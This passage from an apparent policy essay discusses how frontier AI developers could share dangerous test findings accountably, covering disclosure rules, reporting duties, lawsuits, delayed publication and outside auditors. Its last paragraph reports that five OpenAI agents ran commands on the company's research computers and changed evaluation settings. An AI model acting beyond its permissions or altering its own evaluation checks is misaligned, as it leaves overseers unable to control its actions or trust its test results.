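Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and investors would want to know about a finding that might force either company to withdraw its best product. Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but a dangerous test result is not an incident, so that deadline does not apply. People inside the network could also trade on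 what they knew. The fall in cryptocurrency prices during December's encryption scare suggests how valuable such knowledge could be.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Such doubts are a stronger argument against a joint slowdown than against sharing a flaw or a jailbreak, but they are a good reason to let outsiders check what the members exchange.

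A reporting duty should depend on what happened, regardless of whether the developer shared it privately. The developer must report any event that meets the threshold, even if it has already told the FMF, but telling the FMF about an event below the threshold should not create a duty. Both sides can agree on this, because it gives the FMF the protection it wants and guarantees critics that a private message cannot replace a formal report. The 2015 Act already works this way, because it leaves companies' other legal duties to inform the federal government unchanged.

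Lawsuits are harder to deal with. The Act protects a company from being sued for sharing an indicator, but not for the conduct that made the warning necessary. If Alder warned its rivals about a danger and then released the model carelessly, a victim could try to use the warning to prove that Alder knew. Some lawyers would therefore advise Alder to write nothing down. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using the warning itself as evidence while letting them use the underlying test records. Complete immunity would go too far, because Alder could then escape responsibility for a careless release just by warning its rivals.

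### Making private sharing accountable

As a first step, the FMF could publish a summary every six months of how many capability findings members had shared, how long each took to reach the other members, and how many led a member to change a safeguard or delay a release. Publishing the figures some months late would make it harder to link a finding to one of only six companies. The summary would show whether members used the channel, but it could not reveal findings that a member had kept to itself.

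Delayed publication would give the public the findings themselves. When a developer first warned others, it would set a publication date and publish a hash of the claim, so that nobody could later change the wording unnoticed. It would release the claim on that date or when it released the model, whichever came first. For a replication finding, the 90-day limit suggested for a central coordinator would be a reasonable starting point. A company that wanted to sell shares during the delay would have to publish early or postpone the sale, because otherwise its competitors would know more about the risk than its new shareholders.

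Some findings would still be unsafe to publish after 90 days. Outside auditors could read those in full and state publicly whether the developer had warned the right people on time. They would need access to the original test records, because a developer could leave an embarrassing result out of a file it prepared for them. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that an outside group can publish useful conclusions within weeks. A regulator or common fund should choose and pay the auditors, and their contracts should require them to tell the regulator about any reportable event the developer missed. The auditors should read the most dangerous material on the developer's computers.

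Employees can report problems that auditors do not see. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, and the 2015 Act leaves existing federal whistleblower protections in place. Employee reports matter most when an incident has no outside victim. According to an OpenAI account quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, five of the company's agents ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July and changed evaluation settings. No other company's systems were involved, so only OpenAI's staff could have reported the incident if the company had not disclosed it.
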